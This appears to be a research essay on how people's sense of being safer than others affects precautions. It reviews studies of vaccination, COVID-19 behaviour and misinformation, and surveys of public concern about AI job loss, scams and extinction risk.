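*Meta-Analysis of the Relationship Between Risk Perception and Health Behavior* (Brewer, Chapman and colleagues, 2007) combined 34 studies of adult vaccination, mostly against flu, with 15,988 participants. People were more likely to get vaccinated if they thought they were likely to catch the disease (r = .26) and, to a lesser extent, if they thought it would be serious (r = .16).

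These correlations reflect larger differences in behavior than they seem to. In studies with better questions about likelihood, the correlation between perceived risk and vaccination was .28. Brewer and colleagues calculate that if half of all people get vaccinated and half feel at high risk, this means 64% of those who feel at high risk get vaccinated, compared with 36% of the rest.

In five of the studies, people were asked how easily they fall ill, sometimes compared with others their age, which is closer to the self-other gap. People who felt less susceptible were less likely to get vaccinated (r = .24). This supports the idea that feeling safer than others reduces precautions, but when someone says only that she gets ill less easily than others, we can't separate her view of herself from her view of them.

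The link between perceived likelihood and vaccination was strong among sick and high-risk people (r = .42), weaker among healthy adults (.23) and almost absent among medical staff (.07). Brewer and colleagues suggest that medical staff may get vaccinated to avoid infecting patients, or because their employer requires it. Field studies of handwashing cited in *Don't get it or don't spread it* (Jordan, Yoeli and Rand, 2021) give some support to the first explanation, since reminding healthcare workers about their patients' safety worked better than reminding them about their own. People who feel safe from flu may therefore still get vaccinated to protect others.

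Perceived risk matters less for some other precautions. *Multilevel theorizing in health communication* cites a meta-analysis in which perceived risk had an effect of only .13 on screening for bowel cancer, and a smaller effect in the better studies. How people are asked about risk also matters. *Comparison of Different Risk Perception Measures in Predicting Seasonal Influenza Vaccination* (Liao, Wong and Fielding, 2013) studied 505 students and employees at a Hong Kong university and found that feeling at risk predicted vaccination the next season better than a judgement of probability did. This fits Weinstein's finding that optimism was related to interest in precautions only through worry. Similarly, a person may think AI has a 30% chance of taking her job but feel little worry about it.

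### Experiments that raise perceived risk

The data in the vaccination meta-analysis were all correlational, so they can't show that feeling at risk makes people act. Sheeran, Harris and Epton addressed this by pooling experiments in *Does heightening risk appraisals change people's intentions and behavior?* (2014). Raising people's sense of risk increased their intentions to act by 0.31 standard deviations and their behaviour by 0.23. If half of people would normally take a precaution, an effect of 0.23 would raise that share to about 59%.

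The effects were much larger, at 0.98 for intentions and 0.45 for behaviour, when the experiment also led people to believe that the precaution worked and that they could manage it. A frightening warning about voice-cloning scams should therefore do more good if it also explains that a family password works and is easy to set up.

However, the meta-analysis included only experiments that had succeeded in making people feel more at risk, so it doesn't show how easy that is to do. *Do interventions containing risk messages increase risk appraisal*, a meta-analysis of vaccination messages, found that the messages raised people's sense of risk by only 0.16 standard deviations and had no significant effect on their intention to get vaccinated. Their effect on vaccination itself was 0.04, which was also not significant.

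This may look like evidence that perceived risk doesn't matter, but it is about what we should expect. If a rise of one standard deviation in perceived risk increases vaccination by 0.26 standard deviations, as the correlation suggests, a rise of 0.16 should increase it by 0.16 × 0.26 = 0.04. The messages may have failed because they hardly changed how much risk people saw. (The estimate is so uncertain that the close match is partly luck.)

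Intending to take a precaution shouldn't be counted as taking it. Someone can sincerely intend to agree a password with her parents and still not have done it a year later. In the experiments, intentions rose more than behaviour did, and when people also gained confidence in the precaution, the effect on intentions was more than twice the effect on behaviour. McDermott (2016) cites an average correlation of .53 between intention and behaviour, so intentions account for only 28% of the variation in behaviour.

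### When a precaution makes people feel safer

In most surveys about risk, people report their precautions and their sense of risk at the same time. Because sensible people rate their own risk lower after taking a precaution, these surveys can make it look as if feeling safer leads people to take more precautions, even when it leads them to take fewer.

Brewer, Weinstein and colleagues (2004), in *Risk Perceptions and Their Relation to Risk Behavior*, showed this with Lyme disease, an infection spread by ticks. In spring 1999, shortly after a vaccine became available, they interviewed unvaccinated homeowners in three counties in the north-eastern United States where the disease was common. They asked the homeowners whether they were likely to get Lyme disease without the vaccine, and interviewed 745 of them again about 18 months later.

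Of those who had thought they were likely to get the disease, 10% had got vaccinated, compared with 2% of those who had thought it unlikely. So feeling at risk seemed to encourage vaccination. But by the second interview, the vaccinated people felt safer than everyone else. The first column below is approximate because it is calculated from the published percentages.

| Share who thought they were likely to get Lyme disease | Spring 1999 | Autumn 2000 |
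|---|---|---|
| People who got vaccinated in between | About 84% | 22% |
| People who didn't | About 50% | 40% |

In the second round of interviews, people who felt at risk were less likely to have had the vaccine. This was because the vaccine was about 80% effective, and people who had had it were right to feel safer. A researcher who had run only that round might have concluded that fear puts people off vaccination. Only 46 people got vaccinated, so the exact figures are uncertain, but the reversal between the two rounds is clear.

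The same problem affects the self-other gap. Suppose a widower rates the danger of a voice-cloning scam at 5 out of 7, both for himself and others. He then agrees on a password with his daughter and lowers his own rating to 2. His gap has grown from 0 to 3 because he took a precaution. If enough people do the same, a survey will find that people with a large gap are better protected, even if feeling safe makes everyone else careless.

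One remedy is to ask people how likely they would be to suffer the harm if they took no precautions. Brewer and colleagues did this in their first round of interviews, and recommend it because people may also feel safe because of precautions they only plan to take. To measure the gap properly, researchers would have to ask the same question about other people. The widower would then give 5 for both himself and others, before and after agreeing on the password. The AIMS statement that AI "may be harmful to me personally" doesn't mention precautions, so we don't know whether people who disagree with it have protected themselves or think there is nothing to protect themselves from.

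People who have taken a precaution don't always feel safer than people who haven't. *Does COVID-19 vaccination affect risk perception and adherence to preventive behaviors?* pooled six studies with 9,115 participants and found that vaccinated and unvaccinated people saw almost the same risk (70.3 and 70.8 out of 100). Vaccination may still have lowered people's sense of risk. If those who got vaccinated had been more worried to begin with, as in the Lyme study, their worry could have fallen to about the same level as everyone else's.

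### The gap and COVID-19 precautions

A few studies from the pandemic measured the gap between how people rated their own risk and other people's. Kuper-Smith, Doppelhofer and colleagues (2021), in *Risk perception and optimism during the early stages of the COVID-19 pandemic*, surveyed 432 people in the United Kingdom, the United States and Germany three times between March and May 2020. Participants rated their own chance of catching the virus and that of someone of a similar age in the same area. On average, they rated their own chance lower, with a standardised gap of 0.56 for catching it in the following two weeks. The gap was almost twice as large (1.06) for the chance of infecting someone else if they caught it.

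The researchers had predicted that people with a larger gap would do less to cut their physical contacts, but they found no reliable link between the gap and later contacts or later hygiene. The few significant results for contacts, such as a link between a larger gap and more contact with family, didn't appear again in the next round.

This result is weaker evidence against the idea than it seems, because so many people said they were following the rules that there was little variation to explain. In the second round, 68% reported no days of physical contact with friends, and 42% gave themselves the maximum score for hygiene. The analysis of contacts also held people's view of their own risk constant, so it tested the effect of seeing danger to others rather than of feeling safe.

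*Are People Optimistically Biased about the Risk of COVID-19 Infection?* found that, as expected, people in Europe who were unrealistically optimistic about their own risk compared with others' were less likely than realists and pessimists to wear a mask, use hand gel or avoid touching their mouth and nose during the first wave. It cites two other studies with similar results and a third in which the link changed over time. The widower's problem can't easily explain the finding, because people who took precautions had good reason to feel safer, which should have produced the opposite result. But anxious people may both expect to fall ill and buy more hand gel, which would produce the same pattern.

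Jordan and colleagues asked Americans separately how much of a threat the coronavirus was to them personally and to their community. They also asked how strongly people intended to take precautions, such as washing their hands more and avoiding crowds. The table shows how many standard deviations intentions rose for each standard deviation increase in one perceived threat, with the other held constant.

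| Survey | Threat to me | Threat to the public |
|---|---|---|
| 14 March 2020 | 0.07 (not significant) | 0.47 |
| 16 March 2020 | 0.07 | 0.50 |
| 24 March 2020 | 0.19 | 0.37 |
| 17–30 April 2020, before reading a message | 0.19 | 0.44 |

Among people who saw the same threat to the public, those who felt safer themselves intended to take slightly fewer precautions, as Weinstein's research would predict. But the perceived threat to the public made a bigger difference, probably because washing your hands and staying at home also protect other people.

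Looking only at the gap would have suggested the opposite. If the two threat ratings varied equally, the April figures imply a correlation of about +0.09 between the gap and intentions, due entirely to people's concern about the public.

### "Protect yourself" or "protect others"

If concern for others motivates precautions, appealing to it might work better than telling people to look after themselves. Jordan and colleagues tested this by randomly assigning people to read one of three messages, each with a matching flier. The messages presented the virus as a threat to "you", to "your community" or to both.

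In mid-March 2020, when the United States had fewer than 2,000 confirmed cases, intentions averaged 82.5 out of 100 among people who read the community message and 79.9 among those who read the personal one, a difference of 0.16 standard deviations. Mentioning both threats worked no better than mentioning only the threat to the community.

The advantage disappeared when the researchers ran a similar experiment on 3,985 people in the second half of April. All three messages raised intentions by three or four points, and the difference between the personal and community messages was about a tenth of a point. Cases had risen to between 500,000 and a million by then, and the researchers had also rewritten the messages and asked about different precautions, so it isn't clear why the result differed.

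In December 2020, they tested the messages on 152,556 subscribers to a COVID-19 newsletter, with a link to an app that warned people when they had been near someone infected. Clicking the link is real behaviour, although it falls well short of using the app. Among people who opened the email, 6.3% clicked after the personal message, 6.6% after the message about others and 7.3% after the combined one. But subscribers were assigned a message by surname, and each message went out on a different day, so the differences may have had nothing to do with the wording.

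Other researchers have also got mixed results. Miyajima and Murakami repeated the experiment in Japan and found that self-interested and prosocial messages can be equally effective at promoting intentions to prevent COVID-19 (*Self-Interested Framed and Prosocially Framed Messaging Can Equally Promote COVID-19 Prevention Intention*). Jordan and colleagues describe several more studies. In one, Facebook users clicked less often on an advertisement saying "protect your community" than on one saying "protect yourself", but "protect your loved ones" did as well as "protect yourself". In a Danish study, text messages about the threat to the reader or their family raised intentions to stay at home, but none of the messages clearly increased the number of people who later said they had stayed at home.

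These experiments are weaker evidence about the gap than they seem, because the messages didn't change how threatening people thought the virus was, either to themselves or to others. The messages may have reminded people of a reason to act without making anyone feel less safe. The experiments do show that people who feel safe can still have a reason to take precautions if the precautions help someone else.

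People who feel safe from AI have little reason to take precautions that mainly protect themselves and their families, such as retraining as an electrician in case AI takes their office job. They still have reason to check a suspicious video before forwarding it, because that protects the people who would receive it.

### Preparing for other people's reactions

A person who feels safe might take more precautions for another reason. In the late 1990s, people worried that computers that stored years as two digits would fail when the date changed to 2000, a problem known as the Y2K bug. Gallup's *Public Skepticism About Extent of Y2K Computer Problems Proves Accurate* reports that in a poll on 28 December 1999, 37% of Americans thought computer errors were likely to cause major disruption.

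Tewksbury, Moy and Weis (2004) studied how people had prepared for Y2K. *Others Are Misled, Not Me* (Hao, Pulido and Song, 2025) reports that the study confirmed people expected others to prepare too much. Someone who expected the computers to keep working but thought his neighbours would rush to buy fuel had a good reason to fill up his car before they did. The sugar shortage experiment in *Testing causal direction in the influence of presumed media influence* relied on the same logic.

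Something similar could happen with AI. A graduate who isn't worried about automation may still learn to use a chatbot because she thinks all the other applicants are using one to write their cover letters. She would be guarding against their behaviour rather than against AI. If she overestimates how much they use AI, as Purcell and colleagues' participants may have done, she may also be taking more precautions than she needs.

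Another way to study the gap is to ask the same people about both precautions and support for regulation, as Baek, Kim and Bae did for online privacy in 2014. This kind of survey could show whether many people, like the nurse, would support a law but take no precautions. But with online privacy, as with the widower, the precautions may cause the gap. A woman who uses a password manager and refuses cookies has good reason to think that hackers are a greater danger to others, and she may want stricter laws because she knows how careless her friends are. Asking people about risk first and recording their precautions months later, as in the Lyme study, would make it easier to detect whether precautions caused the gap.

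### Checking and sharing information

Hao and colleagues found what looks like the same problem in a survey of 317 people aged 45 to 74 in Chinese cities. Participants rated, from 1 (never) to 5 (very often), how often they shared unverified information on WeChat, the country's main messaging app, and how often their peers shared rumours.

| What people do with important information on WeChat | Own sharing | Peers' sharing | Gap |
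|---|---|---|---|
| Don't check it elsewhere | 2.09 | 2.76 | 0.67 |
| Look for it in a source they trust | 1.91 | 2.79 | 0.88 |
| Compare several sources | 1.65 | 2.91 | 1.26 |

The most careful people had the largest gap between how they rated themselves and their peers, mainly because they said they shared less unverified information. More and less careful people did not differ significantly in how they rated their peers. People who check their facts probably do share fewer rumours, so the result does not show that thinking badly of others makes people check their facts. The gap was also about behaviour rather than harm, so being careful was almost part of its definition.

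Chen and Zhu (2025), in *Processing Fabricated Foreign Risks with AI Fact-Checker*, found the opposite pattern for a different behaviour. They showed 506 people in Beijing a false news story about a foreign threat, such as one claiming that Pfizer had helped the COVID-19 virus to mutate. The story was labelled as verified by either an AI system or professional fact-checkers. Participants rated its influence on themselves (3.19 out of 5 on average) and on others (3.64), and said whether they planned to look for more information about it.

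People who saw less difference between how easily others are misled and how easily they are misled themselves were more likely to plan to investigate for themselves. The coefficient was −0.21 in both groups, so whether the label mentioned AI or people made little difference to this relationship. Chen and Zhu argue that people who think it is mainly others who are misled see little need to investigate, and leave the problem to institutions.

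Another explanation is that some participants felt they were expected to keep up with such stories. Those who felt this more strongly had a smaller gap (r = −.23) and were much keener to look for information (r = .58). Calculating from the published correlations, controlling for this feeling would shrink the correlation between the gap and information seeking from −.22 to about −.10, so the feeling could account for around half of it.

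It is also unclear whether looking for more information was a precaution, because the questions didn't ask whether people wanted to check the story. Someone who believed that Pfizer had caused a mutation might want to read more about it on websites that make the same claim. And because Chen and Zhu used only the gap between how much influence people saw on themselves and on others, the result could come from either or both.

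The gap may even discourage people from sharing false stories. Chen and Zhu cite a 2021 study by Chung and Kim in which a fact-check widened the gap, and people with a wider gap were less willing to share the false story. This is consistent with the Beijing result, because someone who thinks a story is false and fools only other people has little reason to share it or read more about it.

### Voice cloning, chatbots and retraining

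The evidence on precautions against AI is much weaker than the evidence on vaccination. In Chen and Zhu's study, AI appeared only on a label and wasn't the source of the danger. Fu and Li's survey was about AI-generated misinformation, but it measured people's willingness to take corrective action. Chen and Zhu also measured intentions, and neither study checked what people later did.

For voice-cloning scams, the biggest worry is people who feel safe because they trust themselves to recognize a fake voice. If feeling safer is as poor a sign of skill here as it was in Ahmed's deepfake test, many people who don't agree on a password with their family will be relying on a skill they don't have. Researchers could test whether people who feel safer skip this precaution by asking participants how much risk they would face if they took no precautions. A few months later, they could ask each participant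 and a relative separately whether the two had agreed on a password, rather than asking participants whether they intend to.

Dependence on chatbots would be harder to study. A student who thinks her classmates rely on them too much may feel safe because she already limits her own use, or because she thinks her judgement would protect her from harm even if she used them heavily. Only the second reason is likely to make her careless. To help tell the two apart, researchers could ask how much harm she would expect if she used a chatbot as often as she liked. Records of her use would be more reliable than her memory.

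Fear of losing a job to AI may not be enough to make people retrain. About half of the workers in Bracha and Tang's survey weren't confident that they could adapt to AI even with proper training, and Sheeran and colleagues' results suggest that raising people's sense of danger has less effect when they lack confidence in the remedy. Retraining also takes months and may cost a lot, whereas a flu jab takes a few minutes. A claims handler who is sure that AI will take her job may therefore do no more about it than a colleague who feels safe.

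The vaccination research gives a rough idea of how much the gap could affect precautions. Suppose that half of people take some precaution against AI, and that perceived risk affects this as strongly as it seems to affect vaccination. Each additional standard deviation of perceived risk to oneself would then raise the share who take the precaution by about 13 percentage points. In the AIMS survey, people rated harm to themselves about 0.3 standard deviations lower than harm to people in the USA. Raising their rating for themselves to match would increase the share taking the precaution from 50% to about 54%.

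## Catastrophic risk, where everyone would be hit together

A person can expect to keep her job while others lose theirs, or to see through a fake video that fools her neighbours, but not to survive human extinction. A large self-other gap is therefore hard to justify for the worst outcomes people fear from AI. Researchers can also use these outcomes to test whether people give more attention to a danger that includes them.

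### Shared fate

Suppose a disaster has a 10% chance of happening and would strike a randomly chosen share f of the population. My chance of being struck is 10% × f, the same as the average person's. The chance that at least one person is struck is 10%.

| Share of people it strikes (f) | Chance that it strikes me | Chance that it strikes anyone |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.1% | 10% |
| 50% | 5% | 10% |
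| 90% | 9% | 10% |
| 100% | 10% | 10% |

The top row resembles the earlier example of a harm that strikes one person in 100. In the bottom row, the disaster would strike everyone, so the chance that it strikes me is the same as the chance that it happens at all.

Some people are more likely than others to survive a real disaster, so some have good reason to think they would escape. But if the disaster kills a fraction f of the population, no more than 1 − f can be right about this. If a virus designed with AI killed 90% of people, one in ten would survive, perhaps including someone with stored food on a remote island. If it killed everyone, nobody could have been right to feel safer than others.

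People can still think they are at less risk than others when a threat faces the whole of society, as surveys from the COVID-19 pandemic showed. In *When thinking you are better leads to feeling worse*, about 1,000 people put their own chance of catching the virus at 33 out of 100 on average, and their peers' at 42. But they put the chance of dying once infected at 11 out of 100 for both. They apparently thought they were better than their peers at avoiding the virus but not at surviving it, and nobody could avoid an extinction.

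People can still see a shared catastrophe as a greater danger to others than to themselves if they think it is more likely to come after their own lifetime. *Public Opinion about Existential Risk* reports an online survey of 395 Americans, whose median estimates of the chance of human extinction were 1% within 50 years, 5% within 100 and 20% within 500. A 40-year-old who gave those three answers would be placing 95% of the 500-year risk after her ninetieth birthday. She could rate the danger as low for herself and high for future generations without contradicting herself.

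People may also see AI as a greater danger to others than to themselves if they don't really believe a catastrophe will happen. A person may agree in a survey that AI could wipe out humanity, much as she would agree that an asteroid could, without changing what she expects for her own life. Her answers about herself and others would then depend on ordinary harms such as scams and layoffs, which she can think are more likely to happen to other people.

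### "Likely to" and "may"

In the 2023 AIMS supplement, agreement that AI "is likely to cause human extinction" averaged 3.86 out of 7, below the scores for harm to oneself (4.39) and to future generations (5.07). *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) reports that 47.9% agreed with the extinction statement.

The wording of the statements accounts for much of the apparent tendency to see more danger to oneself than to humanity. The statements about harm said only that AI "may be harmful". Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 10% should agree that AI may harm her and disagree that it is likely to kill everyone.

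Respondents may not have taken "likely" literally either. In the same survey, 51.5% were very or somewhat concerned about the possibility of AI ending the human race, barely more than the share who called extinction likely. *Beliefs about the end of humanity* (Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, 2024) found that the median American put the chance of extinction this century, from any cause, at 5%. If nearly half of Americans thought AI would probably cause extinction, the median should be far higher, unless many of them expected it to happen after this century. Some of those who agreed probably meant only that extinction was a serious possibility.

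The high score for future generations fits the idea that the gap returns when the harm is further in the future. If so, the difference between harm to oneself and harm to future generations should be largest among the oldest respondents, who have the fewest years left in which AI could harm them. Researchers could check this in the public AIMS data, and could also count the people who agreed that extinction was likely but disagreed that AI may harm them personally. Those people must either expect to die before it happens or not have considered the two answers together.

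### Voters, experts and newer polls

In *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks* (2024), Gruetzemacher, Pilditch and colleagues asked 400 registered American voters and 120 AI experts to rate how likely each of 18 possible harms to society was and, separately, how large its impact would be. The harms included loss of privacy, financial instability and the collapse of civilisation.

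Both groups rated existential risks as much less likely than other kinds, but more damaging. Voters rated risks as more likely than experts did, including existential ones, and the gap was wider for impact. So people who put extinction low on a list of AI's dangers seem to do so mostly because they doubt it will happen. The survey had no question about the danger to respondents themselves.

The expert ratings may overrepresent people with strong views about AI risk. Gruetzemacher and colleagues emailed 8,000 people who had published at leading machine learning conferences, and only 1.5% took part. A newer survey of 272 experts, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), found little agreement about what to worry about before 2030. Each expert chose three risks from a list of 24. The most popular choice, weapons and cyberattacks, was picked by 26.8% of experts, compared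 with the 12.5% expected for each risk if they had chosen at random.

Recent polls of the public give very different figures depending on the question. Lakshya Jain's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) reports on a poll of 3,008 registered voters. The Quinnipiac University Poll asked adults about human survival in September 2026. The table compares both with the AIMS results and a 2023 YouGov poll of 20,810 adults.

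| Poll | What people said | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Anthis and colleagues, 2023 | AI is likely to cause human extinction | 47.9% |
| Anthis and colleagues, 2023 | Very or somewhat concerned about the possibility that AI will end the human race | 51.5% |
| YouGov, 2023 | The same | 46% |
| Jain, 2026 | It is likely that humanity will go extinct because of AI | 27% |
| Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026 | Very or somewhat concerned that future AI could potentially threaten human survival | 73% |

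The pollsters asked different groups of people in different ways, so the drop from 47.9% to 27% doesn't show that fewer people now expect extinction. Results depend heavily on the question. In another YouGov survey, for example, 41% were concerned that "a technology" would end the human race. That share should be at least as high as the share concerned about AI, since AI is a technology.

Quinnipiac also found that 53% expected AI to do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives, 20 points below the share concerned about human survival. The two questions are too different for those 20 points to measure a self-other gap.

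YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* repeats one question over several years, which makes it a more reliable measure of change. In 2023, 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned about AI ending humanity. By 2026, the figures were 61% and 44%. Some of the disagreement between liberals and conservatives about AI and jobs may come from the work they do. That can't explain a disagreement about extinction, which would kill both groups, so they must differ in whether they believe it could happen or in how much the thought troubles them.

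### The parallel with climate change

Climate change is the closest parallel, because it also threatens everyone and will do much of its damage after today's adults are dead. Bullock and colleagues explain that the three AIMS statements about harm follow a 2017 index of perceived climate risk. Answers about the two risks also show a similar pattern. In surveys by the Yale Program on Climate Change Communication, a little under half of Americans expect global warming to harm them personally, while around seven in ten expect it to harm future generations.

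The people who see this difference could well be right. Heat and flooding will get worse for decades, and a family on high ground in Michigan is safer than one on the coast of Bangladesh. Climate change will hurt some people much more than others, and in this respect it is more like job loss than extinction.

Sharing a danger more equally may narrow the gap, but some of it can remain. In *Perceptions of environmental health risks among residents in the "Toxic Doughnut"*, a study of people living near landfills, 69% saw the dumping of hazardous waste as a high risk to themselves and their families, and 74% saw it as a high risk to their community. For landfills themselves, the figures were 62% and 74%. Neighbours breathe much the same air, but a community has more people who can fall ill than a family does.

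Research on climate policy has the same weakness as the AIMS analysis, because it often measures general concern. Bullock and colleagues cite studies in which people more concerned about the environment or the climate were more supportive of taxes, subsidies and bans on some forms of energy. Such studies can't show how much of a farmer's concern is for his own harvest and how much is for the country.

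A British survey published by Spence, Poortinga and Pidgeon in 2012 came closer to separating personal from societal risk. People who felt that climate change was close to them in time and place were generally more concerned about it. But people who expected it to hurt developing countries were also more prepared to act. Concern for distant strangers may motivate people as well as fear for themselves does. However, the survey measured what people intended to do, such as saving energy, not which laws they supported. It is unclear whether personal or societal risk better predicts support for climate policy.

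### Whether warnings about extinction distract people

Even people who believe in a catastrophic risk may not give it much attention. Some critics of AI companies worry instead that talk of extinction takes attention that should go to harms AI already causes, such as biased decisions and deepfake pornography.

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three experiments that tested this with 10,800 people in the United States and the United Kingdom. Participants read five news headlines about AI's existential risks, its immediate risks or its benefits, while a control group read none. Everyone then rated various harms. The table shows how the existential headlines changed these ratings relative to the control group. A dash means the paper doesn't report that effect.

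| Rating | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1–5) | +0.28 | – | +0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1–5) | +0.18 | – | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm (1–10) | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harm (1–10) | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

If the headlines distracted people from immediate harms, the last three rows would be negative, but only one figure is, and it didn't reappear in the third and largest study. Hoes and Gilardi tested dozens of hypotheses, which makes some chance results almost inevitable. After they corrected for this, only the two figures in the top row and the +0.18 were significant, though the −0.42 came close. So reading about extinction made people take it more seriously without making them less worried about immediate harms, which they still considered more likely.

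However, participants could rate every harm as serious, while newspapers have limited space and parliaments have limited time for debate. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the experiments leave open what happens to funding, expertise and the attention of regulators. For example, a minister who is equally worried about both kinds of risk might only have enough staff to work on one.

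### Expecting extinction without giving it priority

Many people call catastrophic AI risk a priority when they don't have to rank it against anything. In 2023, the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, stated that reducing the risk of extinction from AI "should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that 70% of American voters agreed with this statement in July 2023, as did about 40% of Harvard undergraduates in a 2024 survey. 72.4% of AIMS respondents agreed that AI safety is one of the most important issues in the world.

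But when voters in the poll Jain describes had to pick their two top issues, only 6% named AI. People who expect AI to cause extinction have the strongest personal reason to name it. Of all voters, 27% thought extinction likely, including 25% who left AI out of their top two. That leaves about 2% who thought extinction likely and named AI, or roughly 7% of those who expected extinction. Among everyone else, about 5% named AI. Both figures are approximate because of rounding, but expecting AI to kill everyone seems to have made surprisingly little difference to whether voters named it.

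A voter who can't pay her rent may rank AI third and so leave it off a list of two issues. Some who expect extinction may also think it is centuries away or that no politician can prevent it.

Coleman and colleagues offer another explanation. Across five studies with 2,147 people in the United States and China, participants thought that society should spend much more on preventing extinction, but saw it as one of several important issues. They said the chance of extinction would have to be around 30% for prevention to be the top priority, which is six times the median American estimate of that chance. On those figures, people could put something else first without feeling personally safe. Reasoned arguments did little to change their minds.

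Campaigners tend to believe that warnings about catastrophe lack personal relevance. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested 18 messages about AI on 1,063 Americans. Each participant saw 15 sets of four messages and chose the ones in each set that would most and least encourage them to act, for example by signing a petition. Messages about jobs and children did best, and those about existential risk did worst. Two of the researchers work for the Seismic Foundation, which wants to mobilise the public on AI.

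Trippenbach and colleagues' explanation is that extinction lacks "immediate personal stakes". They mean that people can't connect it to their own experience, even though it would kill them too. But they didn't measure how personally relevant each message felt, and some of their results suggest that personal stakes mattered less than they think. People aged 65 and over responded most strongly to the messages about jobs and children, although most of them have probably retired. Messages about children came second among people without children. In focus groups, participants rarely connected the threat to their own jobs with political action, and often thought it was up to them to retrain.

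These results look more like concern for other people, or for society, than fear for oneself. Other differences between the messages could also explain the ranking. Unemployment is familiar, and parents had recently been reading about teenagers who died by suicide after long conversations with chatbots. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did better than those about existential risk, so people don't ignore every catastrophe. Among 18- to 24-year-olds, existential risk came fourth of the six themes rather than last or second to last. This fits the idea that people care more about disasters they might live to see, but one small age group is weak evidence.

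People who expect the world to end soon respond in different ways. *End of world beliefs are common* reports that a third of Americans think it will end in their lifetime. According to PsyPost, the psychologist Billet and his colleagues doubted that such people simply give up on the future, because some past doomsday movements started revolutions while others waited passively. They found that these beliefs predict how people respond to global risks. Someone who believes God will end the world next year expects to be personally affected, but that belief gives them no reason to support AI regulation.

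### How to test whether personal danger matters

No study seems to have tested whether the self-other gap changes how much attention people give to catastrophic AI risk. As with support for regulation, an experiment would have to vary the danger to oneself and the danger to others separately, which is difficult because making a disaster bigger usually increases both.

Researchers could keep the size of the disaster roughly the same and vary whom it strikes. They might ask Americans to imagine that hackers using AI will cut off electricity to half of the 50 states for a month. They would tell some participants that their own state will lose power, some that it won't, and the rest that nobody knows which states the hackers will choose. The participants' own chances of losing power would then be 100%, 0% and 50%, respectively.

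Participants would then divide a fixed budget between preventing the attack and other problems, such as cancer and road accidents, so that they couldn't give everything top priority. People in the affected states should spend the most on prevention if attention depends on personal danger, but all three groups should spend about the same if it depends on concern for society. Many people live in the same state as their relatives, so the researchers should also compare participants whose families live nearby with those whose families live elsewhere, to separate fear for oneself from fear for one's family.

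This won't work for extinction, which would hit every state, but researchers could vary the date instead. They could ask participants to imagine that AI will kill everyone in either ten or 150 years unless governments pay for prevention now. Participants would have to accept the date for the sake of argument, since forecasts hardly changed what people believed in Menon and Zhang's experiment. Everyone alive at the time would die in both versions, but the participants would be among them only in the earlier one. Those who would spend nearly as much to prevent the later extinction would be doing it for people they will never meet.
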